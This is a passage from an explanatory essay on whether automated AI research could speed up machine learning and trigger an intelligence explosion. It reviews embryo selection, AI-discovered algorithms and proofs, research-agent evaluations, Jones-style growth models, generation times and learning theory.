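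Advocates of genetic selection answer that small average gains matter most among the exceptional people who make many of the big discoveries. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 1.3 people in a thousand score above 145. If the mean rose by five points, about 3.8 in a thousand would, almost three times as many. But the whole population would have to take part to raise the mean that much. If 1% of parents selected embryos, the number of people above 145 would rise by less than 2%. It's also uncertain how closely scientific achievement follows IQ at scores that high.

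Shulman and Bostrom also discuss selecting embryos over several generations without waiting for children to be born and grow up. Scientists would turn stem cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, select again, and repeat the process in the laboratory. They estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds might gain up to 65 IQ points. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice. The estimate applies polygenic scores far outside the range of people they were fitted on, and nobody knows whether such children would be healthy. The children would also need about two decades to grow up before they could improve the method.

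Some people want augmentation because they fear AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent machines, has argued for halting AI development and using the time to make people smarter, so that they could work out how to control such machines. The best-supported method available to adults now is a good tutor, who teaches perhaps a fifth more in the same time. If the plan relied on embryo selection instead, the halt would have to last until the late 2040s even if the children skipped most of today's training, and until 2057 if they didn't.

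## Could machines that learn slowly discover how to learn fast?

Augmentation will probably arrive late or add little, so the first premise depends mostly on machines, and nobody has found a way for them to learn from as little data as people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research with today's data-hungry methods, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether AI systems that are not sample-efficient themselves could do this.

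### Is the plan circular?

A sceptic can object that models would already need to learn fast to discover how to learn fast. Someone who works on a new problem has few examples to learn from, so they have to learn a lot from each failed experiment. Models learn little from a few examples, so they should be weakest at the kind of research needed to find a new learning method. Developers usually fix such weaknesses by paying experts for demonstrations, but no expert can demonstrate how to find a method that nobody has found.

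*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, defends the plan but concedes that there is plenty of code to train on and much less data that shows good judgement about which research to pursue. It also concedes that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly. A shortage of data could therefore delay the automation of AI research.

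The main reply is that a search can find an ability that the searcher lacks. Evolution produced people who can learn from textbooks and teachers, although the evolutionary process can't learn that way itself. It needed only a supply of variations and a test that kept the better ones. Forethought adds that AI companies could run many searches in parallel and aim directly at a general learner, whereas evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. The search would also need to succeed only once, because a learning method is very easy to copy.

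This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't address how much time and computation the search would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, with whole lifetimes as trials, while a company has to train a model to test each idea. The reply also depends on having a test that can separate better ideas from worse ones.

### Two searches that succeeded

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for n numbers. Decades of work had failed to lower the exponent, and many researchers assumed that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language that lets a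 computer check every step of a proof. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead.

Claude's algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The algorithm leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries of the product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

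A month earlier, an OpenAI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to formalise and check it in Lean. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 500 times as many words as a person hears by adulthood. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

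OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass useful ideas between groups.

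Both cases support the reply to the sceptic. Systems that learn slowly made discoveries that experts had failed to make for decades, in the Navier–Stokes case by working on an enormous scale. But both searches had a precise goal and an answer that a computer could check. They also took place in fields with a large literature, so they provide little evidence about whether the models could have succeeded with only a few examples to learn from.

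### Searching for better ways to learn

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the companies have in mind, because it searches for improvements to AI itself. In each round, a language model reads notes from earlier rounds and from papers written by people, then writes a new program. The system runs the program and scores the result, and a model writes an analysis for use in later rounds. Xu, Mi and colleagues applied the system to three parts of AI development.

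| What the system changed | Test | Human-designed baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Average of 14 accuracy tests | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Cleaning of training text | Average of 18 tests | 40.2% | 44.1% |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | AIME 2024, a maths competition | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | OlympiadBench, a larger set of maths problems | 45.9% | 51.0% |

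The architecture search ran for 1,773 rounds and found 105 designs that beat the baseline, DeltaNet, in medium-sized models. The best one beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points when the team trained a larger model on 100 billion tokens, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. Its lead over DeltaNet came mostly from the tests that had guided the search, where it gained 1.5 points, and it gained only 0.25 on six tests that the search hadn't used.

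Cleaning text improves the data rather than the learning method, and the gain shrinks from 4 points to 1.7 when the comparison is with DCLM, the best human-made collection tested. The new reinforcement learning algorithms are the most relevant to faster learning, since they got better results from the same training set in the same number of steps. On AIME, which has 30 questions, the gain is three and a half more correct answers. Xu and colleagues don't report how much less data any of the new methods would need to match the old ones, but none of the results suggests a thousandfold reduction.

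Few of the ideas were new. Only 10.1% of all attempts, and 6.6% of the 105 winners (about seven designs), came from neither the human papers nor the system's own earlier trials. Designs based on earlier trials made up 38.2% of all attempts but 44.8% of the winners, so the system did seem to learn from experience. Xu Weixian, the lead author, said that people always supply the initial purpose and core ideas, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

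### Questions without an answer key

Much research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its attempt as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from the data it was built on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for experiments and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1, both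 clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas. But the agents struggled when those ideas didn't work. The agent on the table question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small artificial tests. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

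Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is close to what the sceptic would predict, since the agents had plenty of feedback and learned little from it. More money probably wouldn't have helped, because each agent left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

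Two questions are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. They used the general criteria of a conference review, whereas *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, grades each attempt against criteria that the original paper's author specifies. Some leading members of the team say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Still, the graders' objections were specific, and many of the faults they found, such as drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests, would count against any paper.

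### How far does success carry over?

The mathematics and the shadow evaluations differed in more than whether a computer could check the answer. OpenAI used a much stronger model and thousands of agents, spent far more money, and had staff redirect the agents when one line of work looked promising. Nobody redirected Opus 4.8 in this way. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI can do research only where a computer can check the answer. To isolate the effect of checking, someone would have to give the same system the same resources on both kinds of problem.

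Research on learning methods lies in between. A contest like the NanoGPT Slowrun has a clear score, so a program could search for more sample-efficient methods much as ASI-Evolve searched for architectures. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations expect quick progress wherever success is easy to measure, including in the efficiency of existing systems. They doubt that this would lead to explosive progress, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest. If those parts took half the time, even infinitely fast work on the other half would only double the pace.

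A score is also less reliable than a proof. For example, the apparent benefit of training on cellular automata disappeared in one test once the ordinary model had better starting values. An automated search that used the original comparison would have counted this training as a success. Suspecting that the comparison was unfair takes the kind of judgement the agents lacked in the shadow evaluations.

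Selecting by score can also discard good ideas. ASI-Evolve dropped any architecture that didn't beat the baseline in a small model after a short training run. A good replacement for backpropagation might well fail such a test at first, because backpropagation has had decades of refinement. A search could keep some poor performers and develop them further, but that would take many more trials or a good way to choose which ones to keep.

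Forethought is more hopeful about methods that do pass. It argues that learning methods carry over to new tasks much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was designed for text but also works for images and sound. A method found on tasks that are inexpensive to run and easy to check might therefore work on messy ones too. These examples are encouraging, but they are methods that spread, and we hear less about those that didn't.

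Developers might also make open-ended research checkable by training an AI to judge it. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, as the human graders did. But that reviewer never saw a good paper, so it may reject everything. One outside AI reviewer also recommended accepting early drafts.

### The paradigm tax

Forethought expects that if AI becomes as good as people at AI research, its abilities will be uneven. There would be far more copies of it than there are human researchers, and it would be faster and know more, but it would still learn poorly from few examples. Its skill with the Transformer would come from millions of human-written posts and tutorials and a great deal of code. If it invented a replacement for the Transformer, no such material would exist for the new design, and it might become worse than people at research on its own invention.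 Forethought calls the effort of overcoming this the paradigm tax.

A company could have the AI write a paper about the new method and include it in the next model's training data. Forethought thinks this would help much less than one might expect, because a slow learner needs thousands of varied examples rather than one good explanation. The AI could write those examples too, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. The company could also improve learning from context, or avoid unfamiliar methods and give up any benefits they offer.

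Forethought argues that the tax would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Every new paradigm starts with no literature to learn from, so the tax should be about the same each time. If each step would have taken less time than the one before, that will still be true when every step takes 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if the tax and the difficulty of producing better-than-human training data together made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

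The argument works only if the tax stays proportional to the length of each step. Without a tax, each new paradigm in the table would take three quarters as long as the last. The other columns show a tax that adds 50% to every step, one that adds twelve months to every step, and one that compounds, multiplying the first step by 1.5, the second by 1.5², and so on. All times are in months.

| Step | No tax | 50% longer | 12 months longer | Compounding tax |
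|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 41 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 20 | 25.5 | 46 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 51 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 14 | 104 |

With a fixed tax, the steps get shorter but never fall below a year, so progress settles at a steady pace. This could happen if teaching a model a new paradigm always took a training run of about the same length. With a compounding tax, progress slows, which might happen if each paradigm built on the last and the models' understanding became less reliable as they moved further from anything people had written about. In this example, acceleration ends once the tax multiplier grows by more than a third per step.

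This disadvantage could also disappear. If an early invention were a much more sample-efficient learning method, later models could master new ideas from a few papers. Forethought expects something like this to happen eventually. A company would therefore do best to look for sample efficiency first, while human writing still covers most of what its AI researchers need to know.

The autumn's mathematics offers some early evidence that the tax can be small. OpenAI's agents used the solution for fluids without viscosity within days of other agents finding it, before anyone had written a tutorial on it. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that on 12 October researchers suggested ChatGPT 6 Pro use "the algebraic approach" on a hypothesis about finding cliques, groups of points that are all connected to one another, in a generalised kind of network. With a little encouragement,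 the model refuted the hypothesis. The phrase probably refers to the technique in the 3SUM paper, then about a week old. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, reached a similar result with two public models and very little human input.

In these cases, a model could probably read all it needed about the new idea in its context, and the rest was familiar mathematics. A replacement for the Transformer might come with new software, new ways of running experiments and many practical tricks that a single paper wouldn't cover. People could supply some of the missing explanations, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did for Claude's algorithm, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. But if AI researchers had to wait for people to understand and explain each new method, they could progress only as fast as people wrote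 the explanations.

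## When would faster learning feed on itself?

Even if machines find better ways to learn, progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement allows enough extra research to find the next one sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two instead take three and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

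Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

### Researchers and ideas

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of the burden of knowledge) introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). In a common modern notation, it is

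dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, some researchers work on the same ideas, and doubling their number raises the pace by only 52%, because 2^0.6 is 1.52. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% every time technology doubles.

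In the earlier example, people who learned twice as fast had 17% more years for research. With these values, having 17% more researchers would raise the growth rate by about 10%. But once technology had improved by a further 21%, ideas would be so much harder to find that growth would return to its original rate. Technology would still be more advanced than it would otherwise have been. To keep the growth rate up, the number of researchers has to keep growing, which is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

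*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much harder research has become. It compared US productivity growth with the number of researchers that spending on research and other intellectual property could pay for. Since the 1930s that number has risen 23-fold while growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. The paper found the same pattern in narrower fields. Growth per researcher fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

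When Bloom and colleagues say ideas are getting harder to find, they count an idea as a fixed *percentage* improvement. They say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A later researcher may add far more transistors to a chip than an earlier one did and still raise the count by a smaller percentage.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the returns to research (doublings of technology per doubling of cumulative effort), which equal λ/β in Jones's model. When growth is steady, we can estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the returns were about five. For the whole American economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by only one or two per cent,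 so the returns were between a quarter and a half. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the returns were at least ten times higher for chips. The finding of Bloom and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on the returns in AI research.

### When software does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency, meaning how much research a given chip can do. If C is the stock of computing power, the amount of research labour is

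L = C × A.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if returns, λ/β, are above one. Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce, which speeds up progress, but also makes new ideas harder to find, which slows it. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 instead, the larger workforce multiplies the pace by only 1.32, the product is 0.93, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

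The table follows both cases, together with the borderline case in which λ equals β, from a first doubling that takes a year.

| λ | β | Returns | 1st doubling | 11th doubling | 21st doubling | Time for the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 20 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 42 years |

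The first case is an intelligence explosion by the usual definition, but a slow one. Software has to become about a thousand times as efficient before the pace of progress doubles.

Returns alone determine whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With no duplicated effort (λ = 1), returns of 1.2 would make each doubling 11% shorter than the last, instead of 7%. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their examples leave out duplication. In those examples, each doubling is 37% shorter than the last if returns are 3, and 35% longer if returns are 0.7.

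Even with returns of 0.7, progress could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, the first five would take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined. The speedup would come from a large one-off jump in research effort, at a time when AI could already do the work of AI researchers.

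Eth and Davidson collected estimates of returns that fall on both sides of one: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The only estimate for sample efficiency is 1.6, for programs that learn to play Atari games. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. They put the chance of an explosion with fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

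Eth and Davidson write returns as r, but Ord uses r for the exponent in dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. The two quantities reach 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. In the first row of the table, returns are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1. With no duplication and returns of 3, his r would be 1.67.

The model leaves out a lot, including most of what learning involves. Ord points out that because it treats progress as efficiency, it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would be more useful.

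### Growth that outruns every exponential

In this model, any returns above one produce a vertical asymptote, a date the curve approaches as it rises without limit. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, that date comes just under 15 years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. The usual view is that the equation would stop being accurate before that date, perhaps after a very large rise in capability.

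His main result is that accelerating growth doesn't have to lead to an asymptote. If the speed of progress is proportional to A × log A, the solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t),

where A₀ is the starting level and the exponent itself grows exponentially. This overtakes every ordinary exponential, yet it is finite at every date. It could happen if the contribution of each AI researcher rose with the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers.

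If improvements feed back instantly, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. In practice, each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and including it makes an asymptote much harder to reach.

A hypothetical system that starts at a level of 2 and squares its level with each yearly generation reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, about 4.3 billion. Its level never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. A second system adds just one unit per generation, but its first generation takes twelve months, the next six, then three, halving each time. Infinitely many generations fit into two years, so this system passes every finite level before the two years are up.

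Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up without limit. If generation times approach zero too slowly, their total is still infinite. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months and the next ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, the first million take more than 14 years, and the total keeps growing without limit.

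Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Better pretraining takes months to arrive, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. If each round kept improving AI by the same percentage but generation time had a minimum, growth would accelerate while generation time was falling, then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

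A floor on how long each generation takes might not make much difference at first. Suppose each generation doubles the efficiency of the software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last. Without a floor, efficiency would grow without limit as the two-year mark approached. If no generation can take less than a month, the software is about a thousand times as efficient after two years as it was at the start, and it improves about 4,000-fold every year from then on. For embryo selection, by contrast, a minimum of about two decades per generation would matter from the beginning.

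Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule one out. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be accelerating, but it would never reach an asymptote if the pattern continued. Ord still counts returns above one as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that companies report their generation times, which would show how far and how fast the loop was shortening.

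### Training the next model from scratch

Training takes about three months, which is a large part of the time between one generation of AI and the next. A method that trained equally good models faster would shorten that time and also free chips for research.

A more sample-efficient method wouldn't necessarily shorten the time between model generations. The longest q0 run saved the most text but processed 74 times as many tokens as ordinary training, so each generation would take much longer on the same chips. But a method that let a model keep learning without starting again could remove much of the delay.

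Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. It starts from a guess that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In Jones's equation, this number of doublings is 1/(λ − β), so λ would exceed β by about 0.2.

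For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same amount. They then need six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, they need two doublings instead of one, so retraining slows the acceleration proportionally most where the explosion would otherwise have been fastest.

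This calculation assumes that halving the computation also halves the calendar time. If a new method reduces the computation in each training step but not the number of steps, it may save much less time. Retraining would then cause a longer delay, as acknowledged in the note.

A spreadsheet model in the same note gives longer delays. It begins when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it did when the note appeared. In the versions with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to training. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

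| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheet applies if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes months.

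The spreadsheet also makes two assumptions that favour an explosion. Its AI adds to its earlier training instead of starting from scratch, and its training time can shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks unlikely. But both of Forethought's calculations support the conclusion that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that training can keep getting shorter.

Eth and Davidson show how much the pace of progress depends on training runs getting shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number fits into eight months. If the runs stop getting shorter, the total time has no such limit, and progress has to come from larger improvements per run or from changes that don't need a new run, such as better prompts and tools.

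### More capable or just cheaper?

The equation L = C × A assumes that enough weak researchers can fully replace one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power used to run it.

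The tasks complement one another, so doing a lot of one can't fully make up for neglecting another. If AI became infinitely efficient but people still had to do some tasks, research capacity could reach at most

L × h^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's central value for σ of 0.61, people who had to do half the tasks would limit research to about six times what they could do without AI. If they had to do a tenth, the limit would be about 370 times. Greater efficiency can't raise this ceiling.

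Greater capability alone isn't enough either. If the available chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and there are 100 human researchers, total research capacity is at most that of 1,100 researchers. Letting AI do more kinds of tasks only divides the same computing power among more tasks.

An explosion therefore needs two returns above one, meaning that each doubling of research effort must more than double both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by human work. In the long run, the lower return determines the pace.

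Tadepalli estimates the growth of efficiency and of the number of researchers from recent trends. He combines four published estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the ratio of efficiency growth to researcher growth is 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than extra training compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that better software raises the ceiling about 20-fold a year, which gives returns of 3.45.

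To see how much the uncertainty matters, he ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of the six inputs at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Growth in efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosions occurred in the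 fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. The median in the simulations was only 2.01, because the plausible ranges extend further in the pessimistic direction. The distribution of task lengths rests on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of over an hour would lower the returns to about 1.4, and if tasks also couldn't substitute for one another at all, the returns would be about 0.5. The method also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so it could easily miss obstacles such as the poor judgement agents showed in the shadow evaluations.

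Tadepalli lists other limitations of his model. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, and it never reaches full automation. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency, so the model leaves out one of the main ways others expect an explosion to happen.

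With efficiency returns of 1.07, an explosion would also be very gradual. According to Jones's equation, if λ was between 0.6 and 1, each doubling of efficiency would take only 3 to 4% less time than the last, and the pace of progress would double after about 15 to 25 doublings. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise the effective amount of computing by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits. Over those 43 doublings, the pace would rise only three- to sevenfold, on top of any initial jump from automating research. If the lower of the two returns was instead 2.2, the top of its 95% interval in the simulations, the pace would double after only two or three doublings of efficiency.

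## What theory is missing between faster learning and faster progress?

These growth models include the number of researchers and the efficiency of software, but not how fast anyone learns. Applying them to faster learning requires knowing how many ordinary researchers one fast learner is equivalent to, and no established theory provides that number. There is also little theory about how much faster a machine could learn or what skills the extra learning would give it.

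### How few mistakes could a learner make?

Ray Solomonoff published the best-known theory of ideal learning in the 1960s. His method takes a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. It starts with every possible computer program as a candidate explanation. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so short programs count for much more than long ones. It then discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

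A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose a K-bit program generates the whole sequence, and the predictor always chooses the bit backed by the most weight. The programs' weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the total never falls below its weight, 2^(−K). The predictor can therefore make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

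Solomonoff's own result, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* dates to 14 years after the theory, also covers worlds with randomness. It compares his predictor with one that uses the true probabilities. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the expected sum of the squared differences between their predictions is at most about 0.69 × K, where K is now the world's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes those probabilities.

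But the predictor would have to run every possible program, many of which never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the usual defence, that a real program can get closer and closer to the ideal. But such a program can't calculate how close it is. Solomonoff's predictor is an extreme case of the exchange in q0, where extra computation reduces the amount of data needed.

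The bound is also too loose to help an engineer. Byrnes estimated that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. If the shortest description of a person's world were that long, the simplified bound would allow 500 mistakes for each of the 200 million words a person hears by adulthood. A written word has only a few dozen bits to get wrong, so the bound would guarantee nothing. It also doesn't limit how well a learner can do if it starts with knowledge that suits our world. For example, a world that endlessly repeats one long, complicated passage is complex to a newcomer, but a learner that has already seen the passage once can easily predict what comes next.

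### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to rule out a generally better learner. Suppose someone has studied a basket of mushrooms and must now label three unfamiliar ones as edible or poisonous. There are eight possible sets of answers. If all eight are equally likely, whatever the basket contained, every strategy gets 1.5 labels right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

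Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never meant to suggest that all worlds are equally likely. A learning method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. A method that expects similar mushrooms to have similar effects does well in our world but would do badly in one where they didn't.

Wolpert uses cross-validation, the practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out data, to show how much scientists take for granted. On average across all possible worlds, choosing the method that does *worst* on held-out data works just as well. No scientist would do that, so scientists must be assuming something about the world, but Wolpert says nobody has formalised the assumption.

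One candidate for the missing theory is that the world is simple. At most one in 512 random strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more, while real datasets can often be compressed a great deal. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned tables about online clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. Language models also gave higher probability to simple number sequences, even before any training. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, that a general preference for simplicity could succeed in all the domains that interest us.

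Wolpert objects that arguments from simplicity don't refute his theorems, because they assume a particular mix of problems. He is right about the logic, but engineers only need methods that work in the actual world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws a narrower lesson, that any method that learns from data alone must have some built-in bias. The theorems allow for a machine that learns much faster than today's, but they don't help estimate how much better the bias could get or how long it would take to find a better one.

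### Where do scaling laws come from?

Practical forecasts rely instead on curves fitted to past training runs, such as the Chinchilla formula. These curves describe how loss falls with more data but don't explain the exponents, which matter a great deal for faster learning. Suppose the penalty for limited data is B / D^0.3, where D is the number of tokens. A method that halved B would cut the data needed about tenfold at every scale. If a method raised the exponent to 0.4 without changing B, the saving would grow with scale. A run that used to need 100 million tokens would need one million, and one that needed a trillion would need one billion.

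Researchers disagree about what sets the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) cites theories based on the geometry of the data, on skills that a model learns one at a time, and on how networks pack many features into a limited space. Its title also suggests that the exponents may be fixed, which would leave only coefficients such as B to explain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) starts from random graphs.

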